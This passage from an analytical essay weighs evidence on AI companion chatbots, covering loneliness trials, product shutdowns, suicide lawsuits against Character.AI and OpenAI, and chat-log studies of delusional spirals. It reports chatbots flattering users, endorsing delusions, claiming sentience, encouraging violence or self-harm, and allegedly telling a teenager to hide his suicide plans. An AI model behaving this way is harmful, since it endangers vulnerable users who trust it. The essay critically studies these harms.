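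The choice of comparison matters more. In the imagined disputes, one chatbot said "you were right" and the other said "you were wrong", so the difference in results combines the effect of agreement with the effect of criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim and colleagues instead compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives and took no side. In their experiment with 1,099 people, a single agreeable conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but this result suggests that part of the effect they found may come from the benefit of being challenged. If so, making a companion only neutral would help less than Cheng and colleagues' figures imply.

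In their main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effects of repeated agreement by assigning 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, many of them unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Compared with the neutral group, people with the agreeable version became more inclined to take personal problems to the AI instead of to friends and family. The gap between their inclination to turn to the AI and their inclination to turn to friends and family narrowed by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.19 standard deviations.

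They were also less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, so less time with others can't explain their lower satisfaction. The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes people judge their friends by a higher standard. The results of a shorter experiment with 592 people fit this explanation. After one agreeable conversation, people expected that making a friend or relative understand the same problem would take more effort, and they felt less need to discuss it further.

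That explanation is plausible, but the main evidence for it is weak. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the difference was a fifth of a point. The researchers measured satisfaction every week, but the group without AI completed only the first and last surveys, so the trial can't show whether the agreeable chatbot made people less satisfied than having no chatbot would have. The trial found no difference between the agreeable and neutral versions in how understood people felt by others or in their emotional well-being.

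Companies also cannot expect users to solve the problem by choosing a better chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 55% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. These participants said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Having a companion, and going without

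The experiments so far compare one chatbot with another, apart from the trial of Replika. Others test whether people are less lonely with a companion than without one, and their short-term results are encouraging. De Freitas reviews experiments, including his own, in which a conversation with a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to an assistant built for practical tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. This seems to have been mainly because people felt heard.

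In one of these experiments, people talked to a companion every day for a week. Each conversation brought relief, but the benefit didn't build up from one day to the next, so companions may provide only temporary relief.

In another trial he reviews, by Li and colleagues, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a supportive chatbot. De Freitas points out that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. If it didn't, it was a poor example of a companion. The two findings are compatible either way, because a stranger may be no better than a chatbot for fifteen minutes, but someone who texts every day can become a friend and introduce other friends.

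Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. People on the longer break also reported more in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (0.10). Their mood and general well-being did not change detectably.

This is the best evidence so far that everyday AI use can make people lonelier, but it provides little evidence about companionship. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, a fifth had never used AI for social purposes, and only 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers suggest that asking a chatbot for a recipe or an idea at work replaces a small exchange with a relative or colleague. Some participants described this, though only 8% mentioned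 turning to people for things they would have asked an AI.

The heaviest daily users gained no more from the break than anyone else, which is evidence against the idea that AI makes people lonely by taking up their time. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more. This fits the idea that users gradually lose the habit of asking other people, although early adopters may differ in other ways.

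The other result is that two weeks after the break ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, even though usage records showed no significant difference between the groups in ChatGPT use. This is harder to interpret. People may have revived friendships that then lasted. But only 442 of the 625 participants answered this survey, and those who completed the longer break earned $80, compared with under $6 for the single day. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who had given up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable and answered accordingly.

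Stopping could have a larger effect on someone like Maya, because her companion takes up evenings she used to spend with friends. It could also have the opposite effect if the companion is her main source of comfort. A trial that blocked only companionship and still allowed other uses, such as asking for recipes, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

### How relief and harm can both be real

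Experiments show that people feel less lonely after talking to an AI companion, but critics fear that the same people become lonelier over months. Both can be true because a conversation can reduce loneliness for an evening while regular use raises a person's usual level of loneliness.

Suppose Maya's loneliness is 50 out of 100 on the first evening, and each chat lowers it by 10 points until she goes to bed. Because she now goes out less, her starting level rises by one point a week. After 12 weeks, she starts the evening at 62, and a chat lowers her loneliness to 52. Each chat still helps as much as before, but she is now lonelier after a chat than she was before one in the first week.

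Less time with friends is only one way this could happen. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that Maya could also see her friends as often as ever but find them less rewarding because they are slower to understand her. The relief may also shrink. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt better after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, by about 2.5 points out of 100. The mood boost from the relationship-seeking chatbots faded over the month, and the two groups finished with the same emotional health.

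Experiments provide good evidence for the relief from loneliness but not for the rise in its starting level, at least with companions. Guingrich and Graziano found no increase in loneliness after three weeks of Replika use, and Zhao and colleagues' result comes from people who used AI mainly for work. The starting level could even fall if a companion helped a shy person rehearse conversations that they then had with other people.

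A slow rise in loneliness would also be easy to miss. If Maya's loneliness rose by one point a week, she would be only three points lonelier at the end of a three-week trial. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is a rise of 0.15 standard deviations, which a trial the size of Guingrich and Graziano's would probably not detect.

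## What do long-term studies and sudden product changes show?

Researchers have surveyed the same people over a year to look for slow changes that short trials miss. Others have studied what users wrote when a company changed or shut down their companion.

### A year on Character.AI

The displacement hypothesis holds that time with an AI companion replaces time with people, and that this loss lowers well-being. *Living with AI Companions* tested it with 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, 439 of whom answered a second survey about 12 months later. The researchers measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how willing they were to confide in them. They measured well-being as the average of six ratings: life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support.

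The first model asks whether earlier use leads to later use, which then goes with lower well-being, after allowing for how people felt at the start. It multiplies two associations, both in standard deviations. For intensity of use:

0.42 (earlier use → later use) × −0.08 (later use → later well-being) = −0.03

By this route, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. The result for confiding was −0.02. For companionship, it was also −0.02 when the researchers judged companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots, but −0.01 and not statistically significant when they used people's answers about their purposes. All of these are much smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, which is already a small effect.

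The second model adds the time people spent with others in person:

−0.17 (later use → time with people) × 0.14 (time with people → well-being) = −0.02

In the paper's data, less in-person contact accounts for under a third of the link between intensity of use and well-being. That link was −0.08 before the researchers added time with people to the analysis and −0.06 afterwards. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's summary that the links between use and well-being were "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction". The remaining link for intensity was no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, it was −0.11 and significant.

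A bigger problem is that later use, time with people and later well-being all come from the second survey, and the first didn't measure time with people. Moving to a new city in the spring, for example, might lead someone to see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot.

The researchers checked whether timing mattered by replacing later use with simulated mixtures of earlier and later use. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as the share of earlier use grew, and only earlier use clearly came before the reported well-being. This could mean that only recent use affects how people feel, or that feeling bad leads people to use chatbots more.

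Most of the people who didn't return for the second survey had left the website that recruited them. Intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back, so the panel is least informative about heavy, contented users. The researchers adjusted for this with a selection model, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers. The fall in raw average life satisfaction, from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, is also misleading because the first figure includes everyone and the second only those who returned.

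The panel provides better evidence about how use develops. A quarter of the participants who returned had stopped using chatbots. Among the rest, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and confided in them more, even after the researchers controlled for earlier levels of both. Some people therefore seem to drift into companionship without seeking it.

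### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

Researchers need more than two surveys to separate the effect of chatbot use on loneliness from the effect of loneliness on chatbot use. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the study used four surveys, each asking about the previous four months, and that 979 of 2,149 people completed all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some social use of chatbots. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these people may not have had anything like a companion.

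Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, and the results differ.

| Measure | Does loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Does chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question on emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Broader scale of social connection | Yes | No significant link |

Lonely people turning to chatbots is therefore the better-supported direction.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says the measures differ because social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use would hardly change it. That is plausible, but a real effect on loneliness should eventually show up on the better measure, and a bad week can more easily sway the answer to a single question. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

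This study is still better than the Character.AI panel for judging which came first, because it relates chatbot use in one period to loneliness in the next. The researchers also asked about breakups, moves and other major events, which didn't predict more chatbot use. That makes some confounders less likely, though a slowly developing depression could still drive both use and isolation. The published results cover loneliness but not hours spent with friends, so they can't show whether displacement explains the link.

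Some AI use may encourage human contact rather than displace it. In another study that Dunn describes, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and half talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The study doesn't show that the AI was needed, since rehearsing with a notebook might have worked too.

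### Why the averages conflict

Findings on heavy use conflict even between studies of the same product. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once. People who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being, but those who named companionship as their main purpose had lower well-being, especially if they also used chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot. The later panel study, by a team with several of the same members, linked intensive use to lower well-being.

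The intensity scale may explain part of this. Besides time spent, it measures whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. Someone who enjoys a hobby would score high on both questions. Many of the heavy, contented users behind the positive result also left the panel.

Stanford HAI's public summary, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), goes further than the data. It quotes a researcher as saying that many people feel lonelier when they engage with AI, but a single survey can't show that anyone's loneliness changed. The underlying paper also found no evidence that companionship use altered the link between a small social network and low well-being, so it offers little support for the idea that companions are especially dangerous to isolated people.

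*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large study of Japanese adults that found the opposite association. Companion users had higher well-being, and the link was clearest among those who were very lonely. Differences in culture, products or the questions asked could explain the different results.

Averages can also hide differences between kinds of users. The table shows how the five groups Sahandi and Banks identified scored on scales from 1 to 7. "Relatedness" is how much the AI gave people a sense of care, closeness and belonging.

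| Group | Share of users | Loneliness | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the AI as an object | 8.3% | 4.05 | 2.67 |
| Disengaged, practical | 27.2% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Neutral, practical | 22.2% | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Casually intimate | 35.9% | 3.39 | 5.10 |
| Closely bonded | 6.5% | 2.63 | 6.00 |

The closely bonded users were the least lonely, which doesn't fit the assumption that a strong bond with an AI is a sign of isolation. But there were only about 30 of them, and most differences in loneliness between the groups weren't significant. Group membership explained 34% of the variation in relatedness but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The loneliness questions also didn't specify human company, so a closely bonded user could count the AI and truthfully answer that she had enough companionship.

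Weekly hours of use had no significant link with either outcome. Maya, who has chatted nightly for a year, could belong to any of the last three groups, and a researcher who knew only her hours would learn little about how she was doing.

### When a companion changes overnight

A company that changes its product on a particular day creates a natural experiment. Users didn't choose the date, so a sudden rise in distress that day is unlikely to come from something else in their lives. Four cases have attracted the most attention:

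- In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Adults in other countries lost it too.
- Soulmate, a companion app, closed altogether after about a week's notice.
- In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed users' access to GPT-4o, a model that some considered a friend.
- In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat by late November. It was under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user.

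Only one of the four changes ended an entire service. Yet users often described the others as losing someone, even when they could still open the app and talk. Researchers call this identity discontinuity, meaning the companion no longer seems to be the same individual.

In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) describes Harvard research by De Freitas and colleagues that compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the Replika and GPT-5 updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

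Those last percentages are shares of the grieving posts, not of all posts or users. Anger at losing a paid feature would also make a forum more negative, though it wouldn't explain why people wrote that their chatbot had become someone else. The reaction on the Replika forum may have been larger because Replika was sold for intimacy. But Replika's change was also abrupt, whereas OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance.

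### Thirty disruptions compared

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases from 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 to find out what makes some product changes worse than others. They searched for news about 79 apps with at least a million downloads each, then searched separately for services that had already closed, and sorted the cases by what changed.

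| What changed | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The companion, character or model disappeared | 11 | Soulmate's closure; the removal of GPT-4o |
| A different model ran the same companion | 4 | A Character.AI update that users found repetitive and out of character |
| One function disappeared | 1 | Replika's erotic role-play |
| Users could talk less or keep less | 7 | Character.AI's ban for minors; Chai showing only 14 days of past chats |
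| Users could talk about less | 5 | ChatGPT sending sensitive conversations to a different model |
| One way of reaching the companion disappeared | 2 | SpicyChat's removal from Apple's app store |

Companies made 15 of the changes because of safety, legal pressure or another company's rules (such as an app store's), 11 because of business trouble or strategy, and five as part of ordinary product development. One case had two reasons.

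Do and colleagues then rated each case high or low on four risk factors, all of which a company could assess before making the change:

- **Relational discontinuity:** the change removes or restricts something that users relied on to keep the relationship going (22 cases rated high).
- **Population vulnerability:** it directly affects children, people with a health condition or another group at particular risk (9 cases).
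- **Communication deficit:** the company gives no adequate explanation beforehand (20 cases).
- **Transition-support deficit:** users get no practical help, such as a way to export their chats, temporary access to the old model or a refund (22 cases).

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within days. The researchers rated this update low on relational discontinuity because users still had the same model and functions, but they rated the later removal of GPT-4o high. Soulmate's closure scores well on communication because users got a week's notice, but badly on support.

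For 19 of the cases, the researchers had enough Reddit data to measure the response. They analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Software trained on earlier Reddit posts flagged language that suggested anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a word list measured grief. The model for each case was, in simplified form:

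expected level on day t = baseline + old trend × t + control forums + jump + change in trend × days since the event

The last two terms apply only from the day of the change. The control forums, which covered films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, help remove the effects of outside events. For example, if a celebrity's death upset all of Reddit, the mental health forum would probably show it too.

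For a typical change, the odds that a post contained anxious language jumped by 10%, stressed language by 6% and suicidal language by 11.5%. Grief language became more emotionally intense. If 2% of posts had contained suicidal language before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%. The plausible range for the change in these odds runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The researchers still counted it as a finding because their statistical rule limits how often a result points in the wrong direction, which is less strict than requiring each range to exclude zero. No jump in average loneliness or depression met this rule.

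The type of change mattered more than the average suggests. When relational discontinuity was high rather than low, the jump in the odds of suicidal language was 46% larger, and the jump in the odds of loneliness was 35% larger. Where companies offered no practical help, the jump in loneliness was 49% larger and grief language was more negative. Poor communication made no detectable difference at first, but depressed language then grew by about 1.4% a day relative to cases with good communication. Population vulnerability made no detectable difference.

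Reassuringly, much of the reaction faded. After changes that broke the relationship, anxious language fell by an extra 2.5% a day compared with other changes. The study stopped after two weeks, so it can't show whether people recovered, left the forum or found another companion. Do and colleagues review an earlier study by Banks of 58 Soulmate users. Many called the app's closure a death, and users often tried to rebuild their companion on another platform.

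These comparisons use only nineteen events to separate the effects of four risk factors, and the plausible range for the 49% figure is 7% to 108%. Finding no effect of vulnerability is therefore weak evidence that children cope as well as adults. The sample also favours bad reactions, because changes that didn't cut off access entirely were included only if they provoked documented complaints.

The study measures the share of Reddit posts that sound distressed, not how any one person feels. If contented users post less after a shutdown and upset users post more, that share rises even if nobody's mental health has changed. The software may also misclassify posts, since "they killed her and I can't go on without her" could describe a deleted chatbot or a suicidal crisis.

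An experiment by Kim and colleagues avoids some of these problems. Do and colleagues report that people warned before an immersive AI conversation ended felt less loss than people whose conversation stopped suddenly, particularly if they were more attached. A single conversation is weak evidence about a two-year relationship, but giving a warning costs a company almost nothing.

### Character.AI changes hands

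Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which a court still has to approve. The company's announcement says the service will keep running and users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

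On those terms, most adults would keep their companions, and the sale itself would rate low on relational discontinuity. The risk would come later if the new owner replaced the model, restricted conversations or closed the service. Minors had already lost open-ended chat and would now lose their accounts too.

The sale also shows that protecting users' privacy can conflict with preserving their companions. TechSpot reported in November 2026 that forty-two state attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats, and people who confided in a chatbot have good reason not to want a stranger to own what they wrote. But without those chats, a companion may no longer seem the same. Asking each user whether to transfer, export or delete their chats would address both concerns better than a single rule.

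### Grief after a loss and harm during use

Users' grief over a chatbot is consistent with the chatbot having harmed them or helped them, though some people read it as proof of harm and others as proof of help.

| | Before the companion | With the companion | Just after it closes | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companion was helping | 50 | 60 | 45 | 50 |
| The companion was harming | 50 | 40 | 25 | 50 |

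Maya drops by 15 points in both cases. The Reddit studies cover the weeks around the closure, and a researcher who saw only those weeks couldn't tell the two cases apart. The researcher would also need to know how Maya felt before she started using the companion and long after it was gone.

The trial that paid people to give up AI assistants found that they became slightly less lonely, but it doesn't settle the matter either. The participants volunteered, knew they would get the assistant back, and used it mostly for work, so their experience was different from losing an AI partner without warning.

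Grief is good evidence of attachment, and it shows that the loss can hurt users whether or not the relationship was good for them. On the counterfactual account of harm, we should compare a badly handled closure with the same closure plus notice and a way to save the conversations. By that comparison, a company can harm users even if its product improved every user's life until the last day. De Freitas makes a similar distinction in the interview with Boles, saying that attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself but exposes users to emotional harm from the company's decisions.

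Character.AI's ban for minors was meant to protect them. Distress among teenagers who lost access doesn't show that the ban was a mistake, since quitting something harmful, such as smoking, can also make people miserable at first. It also doesn't show that the chatbots had been harming them. Some may have gone back to their friends, while others may have lost their only confidant. A regulator who requires such a change can reduce the immediate harm by also requiring notice and practical help, unless the feature is so dangerous that it must be removed at once.

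## Can a death or a delusion be traced to a chatbot's design?

To find out whether a chatbot drives people to suicide or psychosis, investigators start with someone who died or lost touch with reality and work backwards, much as air-crash investigators do. They cannot run a trial because it would need too many volunteers and no ethics board would allow it.

### Testing a single case

The most important test is whether the person would have died or become deluded without the chatbot, or with a safer version of it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so investigators look for indirect evidence.

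For a chatbot to have caused a harm, the person must have started using it before the harm began. If someone was suicidal for years before opening the app, the app didn't make them suicidal, though it may have made things worse. Dates rarely settle whether the app contributed, because risk tends to build over days or weeks with no single tipping point, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*.

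The conversation log should also show the proposed mechanism, such as a chatbot agreeing with a delusion or discouraging someone from confiding in their family. Similar cases should recur, ideally in several products that share the suspect feature and not in products without it.

Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a reaction can also stop the drug, see whether the reaction goes away, and note whether it returns when the patient takes the drug again. *You're Not Crazy*, a 2025 case study by Pierre and colleagues, describes something close to this test with a chatbot. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she was talking to her dead brother through a chatbot. She recovered after hospital treatment with antipsychotic medication, then relapsed three months later while using chatbots heavily. By then she had also stopped the medication and restarted a prescription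 stimulant, so the relapse has at least three possible causes.

### Two deaths and two lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam.

| | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | *Raine v. OpenAI* |
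|---|---|---|
| What the parents allege | A character based on a *Game of Thrones* figure drew Sewell into a romantic and sexual relationship, and he withdrew from the rest of his life | ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him dangerous information and dissuaded him from telling his parents |
| Features they blame | Characters that pass as real people, sexual role-play with minors, weak age checks, no effective response to suicidal messages | Memory of intimate details, humanlike manner, excessive agreement, prompts to keep talking, constant availability |
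| The company's reply | Character.AI expressed sorrow, added a pop-up pointing to a suicide helpline, and argued that the characters' words were protected speech | OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says Adam had been suicidal for years, broke the terms of use and received more than 100 suggestions to seek help |
| What a court has found about cause | Nothing, because the parties settled | Nothing so far |

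Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and died in February 2024. His mother says he became withdrawn and left his school basketball team during those months. That order of events fits her account, but also fits a depression that began for other reasons and made a sympathetic character more appealing.

The log only partly supports her account. In one exchange that the New York Times published, the character told Sewell it wouldn't let him hurt himself or leave it, which combines concern with the possessiveness that Knox and colleagues call attachment anxiety. In their last exchange, he wrote that he would come home to the character, and it urged him to come soon. Those messages read as romantic on their own, but a safeguard that considered his earlier messages about suicide might have detected that he could be talking about killing himself.

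In Adam's case, the order of events is the weakest part of the family's argument. If he had been suicidal for years, as OpenAI said in its answer to the court in November 2025, ChatGPT didn't start his suicidal thoughts. The question is then whether it changed what he did about them. The complaint's best evidence on this point is an exchange in which Adam wanted his family to notice a sign of what he was planning so that someone would stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden. If the quotation fairly represents the whole conversation, a different reply might have preserved a chance for someone to save him.

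The complaint also proposes a specific alternative design. It says OpenAI already blocked users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The alternative is therefore the same product with one extra block, which is much easier to reason about than a world without ChatGPT.

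Both sides can use OpenAI's count of more than 100 suggestions to seek help. It shows that a safeguard existed and often worked, but also that the software repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

### Where the cases stand

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. A judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true, so her order isn't a finding that the app harmed Sewell. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether it did. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré,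 2026) notes that Character.AI had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors. The company's bankruptcy in October would normally pause any that remain.

The Raines' case is still open. In February 2026 a judge grouped it with 11 others, against the Raines' wishes, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Five of the first eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths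 Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### What complete chat logs contain

In a legal complaint, plaintiffs quote the messages that help their case. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller picture, analysing 391,562 messages from 19 people who had become deluded while using chatbots.

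Some participants answered a survey that sought people who felt a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. The researchers dropped logs that weren't in English, that they couldn't read easily, or that showed no sign of delusion. When they could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote. Google's Gemini then applied the codes to every message, using the three previous messages as context. It agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of a sample of 560 judgements. Agreement varied a lot between codes and was barely better than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

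About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories about subjects such as faster-than-light travel, and about half had long discussions of AI sentience. In all but one log, the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. It attributed grand importance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages. One participant, who believed OpenAI had killed his AI girlfriend, wanted to kill the company's employees in return. The chatbot suggested he try to bring her back first, and endorsed retribution if he still wanted it afterwards.

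The researchers checked by hand every message Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent. In response to 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. In response to 82 messages about violence, it encouraged the violence in a third of cases. The paper also gives this last figure as 17%, probably by mistake, since the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases.

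In these logs, chatbots endorsed delusions at length and in detail, which is excellent evidence that the proposed mechanism exists. But every log came from someone who had become deluded, so the logs can't reliably show how often this happens or what it leads to. The paper reports sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, but its definition includes simply summarising what the user said. Without logs from healthy heavy users, nobody can tell whether 70% is unusual.

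The same problem affects the finding that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message. Romance may keep people talking, or people who already plan to talk for a long time may be more romantic.

### Does the chatbot lead or follow?

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users and chatbots form a feedback loop in which a user voices an odd belief, the chatbot agrees, and the user grows more convinced. A sceptic would reply that the delusion would have developed anyway and the chatbot only echoes it, just as people once built delusions around radio and television.

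Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested the two accounts on the same 19 logs. Their model predicts whether a user's next message will endorse a delusion. In simplified form:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + a × (recent chatbot delusions) + b × (recent user delusions)

Each delusional message raises one of the bracketed terms, which then shrinks with every turn. A second equation predicts the chatbot's messages in the same way. Deleting the chatbot's term from the user's equation made the model fit the logs much worse. So the chatbot's messages help predict the user's later delusions, even after accounting for the user's own earlier ones.

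| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded almost at once, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. On average, the chatbot influenced itself most, with one delusional message roughly tripling the odds that it would send another. Once it had told someone they had discovered new physics, it tended to keep making similar claims. If this is right, making chatbots less agreeable would fix only part of the problem, because they would also need to be able to take back what they had already written.

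Mehta and colleagues say that this kind of prediction is necessary for causation but doesn't prove it. For example, a manic episode that worsened overnight could influence both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies.

Labelling errors could also exaggerate the chatbot's influence. Human raters judged that about a third of the user messages the software marked as delusional were not. The software also missed about a fifth of the messages that were delusional. Suppose a user hints that he has been chosen, the software marks the hint as normal, and the chatbot replies that he is a prophet. If his next message is openly delusional, the model will attribute it to the chatbot's reply, even though he already held the belief. Better labels would show how much of the apparent influence remains.

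### A headline about cause

The headline of *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), published in October 2026, included the claim that chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms, New Research Finds". The research was a paper, *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026), that brings together earlier studies and proposes hypotheses but contains no new data. One hypothesis is that people who get used to a companion that is always available may find it harder to return to human relationships.

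The paper also makes a more cautious causal claim than the headline. It says the risk is that AI amplifies vulnerabilities people already have, not that it directly causes mental illness. For instance, validation might strengthen a paranoid person's convictions, and constant availability might feed an anxious person's need for reassurance. It cites the study by Mehta and colleagues as support, so counting both papers as evidence of a feedback loop would count the same 19 people twice.

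Psychiatrists' case reports are consistent with the idea that chatbots amplify delusions. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the reports so far can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

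But a chatbot can cause harm by amplifying an existing tendency. If a man prone to paranoia would have stayed well without the chatbot, then on the counterfactual account it harmed him, however vulnerable he was.

### The cases nobody hears about

Distressed people seek out chatbots, so some users will die by suicide even if chatbots have no effect. The numbers are large. The families' lawyers put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million in August 2025. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, which would mean around 63,000 deaths a year among that many people:

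700,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 63,000

This figure is rough because ChatGPT's users differ from the world population in age and country, but it shows that the number of lawsuits, whether a dozen or several hundred, can't by itself establish that ChatGPT raises the risk. Recurrence across products is also weak evidence. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* cites a review of 36 cases reported in the media in which ChatGPT and Character.AI featured most often, but both are very widely used.

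This objection is strong against arguments based on the number of cases, but much weaker against arguments based on the content of chat logs. Adam's earlier distress may explain why he talked to ChatGPT about suicide, but not why ChatGPT advised him to hide his plans.

Cases also become public because they ended badly, and the same reply may have reached thousands of people who came to no harm. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Some may have been describing role-play or a clumsy answer. Even if only a tenth of these reports are accurate, such replies are far more common than deaths, and most teenagers who receive one survive. A shocking message in a dead person's log is therefore weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the death than it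 seems, though this does not excuse the reply.

A fairer sample would start with patients and then look for chatbot use. Moore and colleagues mention one such study, which searched a large set of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Even in that study, psychiatrists would have recorded chatbot use only if it came up.

Nobody knows how many people chatbots have helped, either. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, cited by Maurich Novelli and colleagues, 30 said it had stopped them from killing themselves. As with the families' accounts, we can't know what would have happened without the chatbot, and some of these students might have survived anyway. Saving lives would be a good reason not to ban chatbots, but it wouldn't justify a reply that tells a boy to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family.

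### A defective product and a proven cause

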